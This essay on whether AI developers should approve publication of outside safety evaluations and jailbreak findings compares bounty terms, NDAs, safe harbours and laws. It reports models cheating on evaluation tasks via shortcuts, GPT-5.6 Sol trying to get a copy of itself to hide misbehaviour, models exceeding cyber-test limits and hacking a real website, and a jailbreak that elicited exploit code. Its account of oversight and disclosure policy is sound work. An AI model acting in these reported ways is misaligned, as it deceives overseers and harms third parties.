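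OpenAI's announcement does not include disclosure terms, but SecurityWeek reported that the programme runs on Bugcrowd and follows the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. An undated version of the security bounty's rules on Bugcrowd, which OpenAI may since have changed, requires researchers to keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do so within 90 days of receiving the report. This is close to coordinated disclosure, except that 90 days is only a target, and researchers must keep waiting if OpenAI misses it.

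The security bounty excludes jailbreaks too. OpenAI explains that problems with a model's behaviour are not discrete bugs it can fix directly, and that solving them often takes substantial research. This is a fair reason for not paying per bug, but the exclusion also leaves jailbreaks without even a target date for publication. OpenAI does extend its safe harbour to research on model behaviour that follows the bounty's rules. The rules do not make clear whether a researcher must keep a jailbreak confidential to qualify, so one who wants this protection would be wise to ask before publishing.

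### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic started a second jailbreak programme after a bypass of its safeguards led to the suspension of two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the events. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

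The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to the company, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. The jailbreak may have mattered less than the reaction to it suggests, but these claims come from a company defending its product. The episode shows why a developer might want to hear of a jailbreak before anyone else.

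Anthropic announced the new programme the same day. Researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. Neither that announcement nor Anthropic's longer post on the model's cyber safeguards mentions an NDA, a deadline or a requirement to get consent before publishing, so a researcher would have to check the programme's rules before submitting.

The longer post does indicate how Anthropic thinks about publication. It contains a draft scale for rating a jailbreak's severity, based on four scores:

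- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

A technique that is already public gets the highest score on the last measure, and one that "is kept confidential by a trusted reporter" gets zero. Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional severity level, which it may raise but not lower.

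This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't have. But Anthropic also plans to use the scale to decide how to respond to new jailbreaks. A researcher who keeps her technique private may lower its rating and the urgency of fixing it, while publishing it would raise the rating. The scale could therefore give a frustrated researcher a reason to publish details that help attackers.

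### Publishing from an ordinary account

Researchers who use an ordinary account do not sign an NDA. OpenAI welcomes their publications because it thinks outsiders should be able to evaluate its products and understand their weaknesses. Its sharing policy does not require them to submit a draft, wait for approval or leave out the model's name.

OpenAI's policy has two conditions that bear on jailbreaks. It asks researchers to report any safety or security problem immediately through OpenAI's disclosure programme, and it says OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users" when a publication concerns security or misuse. It does not define those actions, which could mean repairing the flaw, closing an account or asking the researcher to delay publication. The policy is also old enough that its suggested wording for authors refers to GPT-3, so a careful researcher would check it against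 OpenAI's current terms.

Researchers who receive free credit work under much the same rules as ordinary account holders. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* directs applicants to the same sharing policy and keeps them bound by OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI lists misuse among the programme's areas of interest and asks how "red teaming", meaning deliberate attacks that test a model's defences, could help developers. A researcher who studies this may send requests that look just like misuse. If OpenAI warns or suspends her and she believes it made a mistake, she can appeal.

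Anthropic's subsidised programme offers less protection for this kind of work. Anthropic acts against any organisation, including grant holders, whose prompts break its usage policy often enough to cross a threshold. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to request an exemption. This favours people with contacts inside the company, who may also be the least willing to embarrass it. Everyone else can test under the bounty, but it does not give them permission to publish.

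Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from intentionally bypassing the company's safeguards, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The company may warn users who break the policy, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. Neither the policy nor the page on subsidised access restricts what researchers publish about their results. But a paper that names a Claude model and reports a jailbreak success rate is evidence that its authors broke the policy, unless they had authorisation. A safe harbour for such research would address the risk of penalties.

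Losing an account can also damage research that is already public. Anthropic forbids anyone it has banned from returning through a different account. A banned researcher could not rerun her experiment to answer a critic, or check whether a fix worked, without breaking the policy again. She would have to rely on someone else to replicate the result, who would face the same risk of being banned and may get a different answer if Anthropic has since updated its classifiers.

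A researcher who publishes on her own may also have trouble convincing readers. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic disputed a public claim that somebody had jailbroken the model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that such disputes usually produce little reproducible evidence on either side, and that people tend to settle them by deciding which institution to trust. It added that AI has no established disclosure process comparable to the CVE system, the public catalogue that numbers known software flaws. In a bounty, the developer tests each submission and can confirm that a jailbreak works, but the participant may not share that confirmation.

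### One jailbreak by each route

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models and produces dangerous answers about biology and cyberattacks. The table shows what she could publish by each route under the companies' public terms. The consent column refers to consent to publish, and she may still lose her account for an unauthorised attack.

| Route | May she publish? | When? | Whose consent? | May she name the model? |
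|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Only with permission | No date set, even after a fix | Anthropic's | Only with permission |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Not stated in the announcements | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's policy and bounty for security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's open reporting form | No restriction stated | No wait stated | None stated | No restriction stated |
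| Anthropic account, paid or subsidised | No ban in the usage policy | No wait stated | None stated | No restriction stated |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | Only if OpenAI releases her from the NDA | No date set | OpenAI's | Only if OpenAI agrees |
| OpenAI's safety and security bounties | Jailbreaks excluded | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| OpenAI account, paid or subsidised | Yes | No wait stated, but she should report the flaw immediately | None required by the sharing policy | Yes |

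## The case for developer approval before publication

OpenAI and other developers have said little to defend a right to block publications that are accurate and reveal no secrets. In its November 2025 post, OpenAI gives two reasons for approving what assessors publish: to protect confidential information and to check facts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on how its members use outside assessors, discusses confidentiality at length but does not call for a veto. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains how evaluations go wrong but does not discuss approval rights.

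These documents and a few other statements by developers still offer grounds for a serious case. Assessors may unknowingly reveal secrets or misread their own tests, and publishing a working attack can help people cause harm. Developers may also share more if they control what is published. Only this last argument supports a right to refuse a whole report.

### Assessors may reveal secrets without realising it

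An assessor of an unreleased model sees a lot that competitors would like to know, and she may reveal some of it by accident. A detail's value to competitors depends on what they already know and what the developer plans to do next, and she usually knows neither. Suppose she quotes a paragraph of the model's raw reasoning to show that it planned to deceive a user. A rival might learn from that paragraph how the developer trains its models to reason. Suing her afterwards wouldn't make the information secret again, so the developer wants to review her draft before she publishes it.

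The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and model weights. It also wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. In a comment to the US government, Anthropic (2023) asked for auditors who could protect valuable intellectual property, because its theft could threaten national security.

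METR accepts part of this argument, although it considers agreements without approval rights an improvement. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property.

The argument supports a clause that lets the developer remove specific secrets. Once they are removed, the developer has no objection of this kind to the rest of the report. Careful assessors can catch many secrets themselves. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. But assessors can only sort a detail correctly if they recognise that it is sensitive, so some review by the developer still makes sense.

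The more serious objection is that a developer who decides what counts as secret may remove embarrassing material by calling it secret. An outsider who sees the full text can check for this. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found that the company's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version accurately showed where they were. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report again in 2026, according to METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

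Anthropic has since written a similar check into its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer checks whether the redactions are justified and whether they matter to any disagreement between the reviewer and Anthropic. In both cases the company was redacting its own report, but the same check could work for redactions to an assessor's report.

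A developer can answer that the secret and the finding are sometimes the same, as when an attack exploits the design of a monitoring system. If the assessor cuts the explanation, readers get an alarming claim they can't check, and the developer can't rebut it without revealing the secret. This is a real difficulty, but it affects only one finding, and the assessor could still publish the rest of her report and state that she had left something out.

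### Assessors may misread their own tests

OpenAI argues in its playbook that a test result depends on much more than the model. A major influence is the harness, the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model may complete a long task in one harness and never complete it in a simpler one. Results also depend on the budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When the UK AISI raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a cyberattack exercise, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

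Scoring can also mislead. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and a report that printed only one would have badly misled readers.

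Attack results have the same weakness. An assessor who tries only simple prompts may conclude that safeguards are strong when an expert could break them. The UK AISI's specialists built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. OpenAI cites this as a reason to test against the strongest credible attacker. But it also warns that an assessor with an unrealistically large budget could make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

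Readers may also assume that a test used the product they can buy. In August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of external cybersecurity tests, and it stressed that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In one incident, the testing company Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real website's by chance. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and a model broke into the real site. The headline "OpenAI model hacks website" would be true but would omit the reduced safeguards, the configuration error and what the models had been told.

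The Frontier Model Forum adds that the field has no technical standards for these evaluations, and that outside assessors' methods vary in quality. Google DeepMind has taken the most control over how results are interpreted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). This lets the company apply one scale to every tester's results, but readers don't see how the testers would have rated the harms.

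All of this supports a right to read a draft and comment on it, but not a right to refuse publication, because an assessor can correct an error or print the developer's objection beside her own view. The playbook's examples also show that assessors can find such problems without the developer's help. METR's evaluation identified the shortcuts in the GPT-5.4 results, and METR reported how much the GPT-5.6 Sol figure depended on the treatment of cheating.

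Developers make mistakes too, and they have less reason to correct the ones that make them look good. A weak harness, for example, can make a model look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI deserves credit for warning about this as prominently as it warns about exaggerated results, but a company reading a draft shortly before a launch will probably check a claim that its safeguards failed more carefully than a claim that they worked.

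A developer might answer that a correction reaches fewer people than the original headline, so it needs to catch errors before publication. This is a good argument for giving the developer enough time with the draft, but a weaker one for a veto, because the developer can use that time to prepare its own response and publish it on the same day. The other cyber-test incident took place at the UK AISI in July, and OpenAI explained the test conditions in its own post, which linked to the institute's account.

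The developer may also need more than the draft to check the facts. To dispute a success rate, the developer may want to see the prompts and answers behind it, while the assessor may want to keep the prompts private so that nobody trains a model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to protect. A right to comment therefore works best if the agreement also specifies what evidence the developer may see.

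### A working attack can help people cause harm

If an assessor publishes a jailbreak that still works, anyone can copy it. The developer may need weeks to train a new filter, and other companies' models may have the same weakness. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a technique higher once it is public.

OpenAI does not mention misuse among its reasons for approving assessors' publications. The Frontier Model Forum raises a related concern about the documents that developers give to outside reviewers. It wants them to be complete, but warns that detailed information about safeguards "could enable exploitation". This warning applies more strongly to a public report, because anyone can read it, not just reviewers the developer has chosen.

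Some public bodies share the concern, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), the institute says evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default. It wants them to state what they tested and how, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are, and what relationship they have with the developer. But it makes an exception for attack methods, because publishing every detail of a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the model.

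The institute recommends different levels of detail for different readers:

- The public should get enough to understand and judge the results, such as a general description of the test, but nothing that would help an attacker.
- Governments and other trusted bodies may receive more sensitive information under suitable controls.
- Developers may need the full details of a vulnerability so that they can repair it.

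For a universal jailbreak, the assessor would send the working prompts to the developer, and perhaps to a government institute, while publishing the model's name, the success rate and a general description of the test. The assessor would have to check that readers could not work out the technique from that description.

The danger of a working attack is therefore a reason to withhold operational detail and perhaps, if such delays protect users, to impose an embargo while the developer repairs the flaw. Neither measure requires the developer to approve the report. The Canadian institute lets evaluators decide what to withhold and expects them to be able to share jailbreak methods with trusted government bodies. Under OpenAI's published contract wording, an assessor would need written approval even to share the methods with those bodies.

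A developer can answer that assessors sometimes misjudge what is dangerous. It may know that a description that seems vague points to a weakness in another of its products, or that attackers have already found half of the method and need only a hint. It also knows how close it is to a fix. The Canadian institute itself says that evaluators must carefully analyse what readers could infer from a report, and the developer has information that would improve that analysis.

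This is a strong reason for an assessor to consult the developer and give its warnings a lot of weight. But a developer that has the right to block any publication on safety grounds can also suppress the fact that its safeguards failed. OpenAI has shown that such suppression is often unnecessary. In its playbook, it reports the UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and explains in general terms how the attack worked, without printing the prompts.

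### Developers share more if they control publication

OpenAI says that assessors sign NDAs "to enable sharing" of confidential information that supports their work. By default it offers models and information meant for the public, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The same reasoning can extend to a developer's right to approve publications, because a company takes less risk in opening its records to an outsider if it can stop a damaging publication.

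If the company's lawyers have no control over the final report, they must examine every document before an assessor sees it, imagine how she might use it, and hold back anything doubtful. If they can review the report at the end, they can let her see far more at the start, including material that turns out to be irrelevant. An approval right also offers more reassurance than a right to remove named secrets, because it covers risks that nobody thought to list in the contract, and the most damaging finding may be one of these.

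OpenAI's work with METR on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a developer may share under such terms. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the models' raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR believes that outsiders need deep access to the company's internal systems to establish whether future models are learning to evade monitoring. If a developer will grant that access only in return for a veto over publication, an assessor could reasonably agree.

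OpenAI also approved a METR report that was not especially flattering. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. Approving this report is better evidence of OpenAI's restraint than approving METR's earlier, more reassuring ones. However, METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it treated OpenAI's detection and disclosure of the incidents as a good sign. OpenAI has not yet publicly had to decide whether to approve a METR report that concludes a model is too dangerous to release.

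Critics reply that a veto reassures the developer because it lets the developer block findings that are true and harmless but embarrassing. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* claims that few companies empower outside researchers to test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". If that fear holds developers back, an approval right may secure more access by letting them keep the flaws hidden. Although the assessor learns more, the public may learn less than it would from a shallower test whose results she could publish freely.

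Critics can also point to METR's 2026 assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no veto over the public report, yet METR says they gave it more direct access to non-public information than it had received in earlier evaluations. Developers can answer that the companies kept other protections, such as the right to withdraw silently. The case for limited review depends largely on whether such protections are enough.

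Developers can also argue that outside testing makes models safer even when the public reads little about it. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them towards dangerous capabilities to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its final procedure in response. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors improved the work mainly through private advice to OpenAI, which is a good reason to value access even on restrictive terms. However, OpenAI does not say that it would have refused the review without a right to approve what the assessors published.

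## The case for publishing without the developer's consent

The opposing view is that a developer may read a draft, comment on it and ask for more time, but may never stop publication. Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed something close to this in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, when he argued that outside assessors should be free to release their main findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI also backed "editorial independence" for assessors. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

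The case for publishing without the developer's consent first developed around models already on sale. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test released models in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and co-authors, covered how outsiders should report flaws. Two papers from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models*, dealt with assessors who see non-public models and records.

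The full position, that nobody should need a developer's permission to publish a finding, goes further than most of its sources. Longpre and colleagues would have researchers keep a flaw's details confidential for an agreed period, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts redacted public reports. But together, their arguments against developer control make a strong case for the full position.

### The developer chooses which judgments appear

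A company that can refuse publication can hire a strict assessor, learn what is wrong with its model and keep the report to itself. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron needed its auditor to ignore the fraud, but a company with a veto can mislead the public just as badly even if the assessor does everything right.

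The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats control over disclosure as part of an assessment's independence, along with control over which systems the assessor examines and what they may ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. It would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor.

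Readers can't tell from the reports a developer approved how many others it refused. So if a developer says it rarely refuses a report, they can't verify that claim, even when it has approved an unflattering one, as OpenAI did with a METR report.

Suppose a model is equally likely to have weak or strong safeguards. A good tester would break weak safeguards 80% of the time and strong ones never. Readers know that one tester has examined the model, and they hear of no break. If she was free to publish, the chance that the safeguards are weak falls from 50% to about 17%. If the developer blocks three-quarters of reports of a break, the chance falls only to 44%. If it blocks all of them, the chance stays at 50%. Readers who don't know how often the developer uses its veto can't tell which figure applies. This also hurts a developer with strong safeguards, because it gets little credit for a test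 that found no break.

### Other companies and users may share the flaw

A flaw in a model can harm people who have no contract with its developer. Another developer may have trained its model in a similar way, and thousands of businesses may have built products on the flawed model. Under OpenAI's published contract wording, an assessor needs approval before warning any of these companies. The developer could warn them itself, but it has little commercial reason to help a competitor or to tell customers that the product they bought is flawed.

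Those customers would struggle to find the flaw themselves. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that organisations using AI rarely have the information from developers that they need to test it in their own setting. They cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its own algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for that data, the agency could not supply it credibly, completely or on time.

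*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it affects. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Avijit Ghosh presented a related scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure. It included fuller documentation of each model, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that would change as people found new uses for AI. Ghosh noted that AI has no unified list of products and weaknesses, so two people reporting the same flaw to different companies might never learn of each other's reports.

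These schemes work only if the researcher is free to tell more than one company. An NDA that allows her to speak only to the developer defeats them, even if she never wants to tell the public.

### Researchers who need to publish

A doctoral student can't put a confidential finding in her thesis, and a lecturer can't list it when applying for a permanent post. Both would take a serious risk by spending six months on a model whose developer could block the resulting paper. A commercial testing firm risks less because the developer pays for the work even if the findings stay confidential.

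Approval rights therefore affect who does the testing as well as what they publish. Kalkar and colleagues report a concern that many evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the staff of the companies they assess, which could produce a "monoculture". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that evaluations of AI's social impact consistently underrepresent people from the Global South. Publication terms did not cause all of this, but terms that deter academics make it harder to bring in people whose living doesn't depend on the developer.

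Nobody has counted the academics who turned down access because of a publication clause, so the size of this loss is unknown. These academics can still publish tests of public models, which OpenAI welcomes in its sharing policy. The loss is greatest for questions that require deeper access, such as whether a safeguard works because the model itself is safe or because a separate filter blocks its answers.

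### Fear of losing access

A developer can discourage publication without refusing permission, for example by suspending researchers' accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In one case they did describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation after the artist's evaluation found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company gave no refunds and made it difficult to open a new account by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

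Such cases make other researchers more cautious. According to Longpre and colleagues, some choose milder attacks to study, and some share their findings only with a few personal contacts. These findings don't reach the public, even though nobody has refused permission to publish them.

This evidence dates from early 2024 and comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out people who didn't do the research because of the risk. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* repeats the warning in 2026 but cites Longpre and colleagues for it, so it is not independent evidence.

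More recently, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. They told readers they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Reuters reports that this worry shaped their judgment calls as they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. I think this is the best evidence of the pressure, because the two organisations had nothing to gain by admitting it.

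Abolishing the veto would not remove that pressure. METR could publish whatever it liked and still worry that the next company would not invite it to do an evaluation. In Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic says that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing a chapter of the company's August risk report, and that Anthropic will then consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights. SecureBio may be entirely frank, but it faces similar pressure because Anthropic will decide what it may publish next time.

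Some advocates therefore want to take the choice of assessor away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, financed mainly by the AI companies, that would select and pay assessors. They also propose a protected channel for reporting attempted interference and penalties for companies that retaliate. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that asks for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

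### What a safe harbour would protect

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises, one to protect researchers from lawsuits and the other to protect them from losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute post accompanying the paper, announced an open letter asking companies to make both.

The legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue. In the United States a developer might otherwise sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers access to a computer without authorisation, or section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting around technical locks on copyrighted work. It is unclear how well either law fits a jailbreak, and a student can't afford a lawsuit to settle the question. The developer would also waive any terms of use that forbid the research. In return,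 the researcher would follow the developer's disclosure policy, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and respect their privacy.

Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company not be able to decide alone whether the researcher acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw its promise as soon as a finding embarrassed it. Under their proposal, the researcher would have to be able to justify her conduct in court afterwards.

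A company that promises not to sue researchers can't stop a prosecutor from charging them, and generating some kinds of content is a crime in some countries even for research. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the Stanford HAI workshop that existing legal protections cover tests of software security, and that lawmakers need to explicitly extend them to tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

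The technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly restricted. It would also promise not to use the risk of unfavourable results as a reason to limit research. To tell researchers from attackers, it could let universities or non-profits vouch for people and give them traceable access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data.

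OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper. Anthropic's current safe harbour for security research still excludes jailbreaks.

Neither the legal nor the technical safe harbour would release a researcher from an NDA. The legal safe harbour, as drafted, waives the terms of use and usage policies that every customer accepts. An NDA is a separate contract, which the researcher usually signs in exchange for money or access that ordinary customers don't get. If she publishes anyway, the developer can sue her for breach of contract without relying on computer-crime or copyright law. The technical safe harbour only protects her account.

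A company could make a broader promise that also covered NDAs, but the 2024 proposal deals with released models that researchers can test without signing one. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls on policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for auditors as well as researchers, provided they follow established best practice. For an assessor under contract, though, the most direct protection is a clause in the contract that lets her publish.

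### What the law provides

Legislation could also create a right to publish, but lawmakers have so far done more to require audits and regulate auditors than to protect what auditors publish.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closest for AI models. Appendix 3.5, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Evaluators must also get "appropriate" access, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think could range from sending ordinary queries to inspecting and retraining the model, depending on the risk.

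Those duties concern testing. The Code deals with publication in Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release. In the July 2025 version, signatories promise not to take legal or retaliatory action against external evaluators for publishing their findings, if the evaluators meet certain conditions. One condition is that they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. A signatory would struggle to reconcile this promise with an NDA that let it refuse publication outright. But evaluators are not parties to the Code, so they may not be able to enforce the promise themselves.

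Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and the developer must post the auditor's report with any redactions. The public can therefore read at least part of the report even if the developer dislikes it. But the provisions described by the Future of Life Institute and by Charnock, Williams and colleagues don't give the auditor a right to publish the parts that the developer removed.

California passed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law does not require developers to use one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Kalkar and colleagues describe both laws as rules about who may act as an auditor, so an auditor would need to check the statutes before relying on them for a right to publish.

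Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a useful comparison, although it covers very large online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. It lets approved researchers obtain platforms' internal data to study risks to society. They must show that their request is "necessary for, and proportionate to," their research, and the platform may ask for changes to the request or offer different data. Researchers must also commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time, subject to users' rights. This is a duty rather than a right, but a platform would struggle to justify blocking publication that researchers had to promise in order to get the data.

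| Rule | What it requires | Right to publish? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories arrange external evaluations and give appropriate access | Partly: signatories promise not to retaliate over publication, on conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers commission annual audits from 2028 | The developer must publish a redacted report; no separate right for the auditor in the provisions described |
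| California SB 813 | The state designates verification organisations, which developers need not use | None in the provisions described |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register by 2029 | None in the provisions described |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Large platforms give approved researchers data | Researchers must commit to publishing |

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might discourage a developer from suing over a critical report. But the draft has not become law, and a developer could argue that deliberately breaking an NDA is wilful misconduct.

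### Publishing a result without the method

Opponents argue that some attack details should never be public. Most advocates of free publication agree, but they distinguish between publishing a result and publishing a method. A researcher can report that a universal jailbreak got answers to 60 of 100 dangerous questions from a named model without publishing the prompt. The Canadian AI Safety Institute already recommends something like this. A veto lets the developer block the result as well as the method.

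Researchers don't always know how much to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that people had very different ideas about whether to release their findings, their methods or the working attack. Without clear guidance, some may share too much and others too little. Agreed norms would help with both problems, while a developer veto addresses only oversharing.

A result published without its method is harder to check. If the developer denies that the jailbreak works, readers have to choose whom to believe, as they did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a tiered system that could address this, in which the company and the body that oversees evaluators would receive the full record. Anyone settling a dispute would see the relevant parts, and a business using the model would see the findings about its own system. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymous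 findings combined from many evaluations, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A panel of other evaluators would review disputed findings, and any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record. Kalkar and colleagues accept confidentiality agreements that protect sensitive information, but not ones that let a company suppress material findings. Much of this system doesn't exist yet, as they acknowledge, and bounty participants currently have no such panel to review a disputed finding.

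Sometimes even the result reveals too much. If a researcher reports that a filter misses requests written in one unusual format, a skilled attacker needs little more. The researcher can leave out the format, but she may not realise how much it reveals. Publishing too much is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a method once attackers have copied it, whereas she can publish a withheld finding later. She therefore has good reason to wait and consult someone who understands the attack. But that person need not work for the company whose safeguards failed, and consulting them does not give them a veto over publication.

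The distinction between results and methods is less useful when a finding includes a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such cases can lead to arguments and redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors and companies publish a summarised or redacted version, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report.

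## The case for limited review with redactions reported

Under limited review, the developer may remove specified kinds of confidential information, but the assessor controls the rest of the report and must tell readers if a removal matters to her conclusions.

Suppose an assessor breaks an unreleased model's safeguards in 12 hours by exploiting the design of its monitoring system. The developer may remove her explanation of the monitoring system, because competitors and attackers could use it. She still publishes that she broke the safeguards, how long it took and her success rate, and she adds that the developer removed part of the explanation.

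The public note about redactions is meant to stop a developer from hiding an embarrassing result by calling it a secret. Readers will probably trust a company less if they learn that it removed something important from a report on its safeguards, so the company has a reason to redact sparingly. METR tried two versions of this arrangement in 2026.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. As METR describes it, the work had four steps:

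1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. It also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which pieces of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a courtesy draft one week before the planned publication date.

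Before METR wrote the public report, the companies approved the facts it could include. For example, a company could let METR describe an incident that the company's monitoring had missed but not let it disclose how many staff review alerts. The company had no right to approve METR's conclusions about the incident.

METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the process to run periodically, whether or not a launch was near. This let METR publish conclusions about internal models without waiting for their release.

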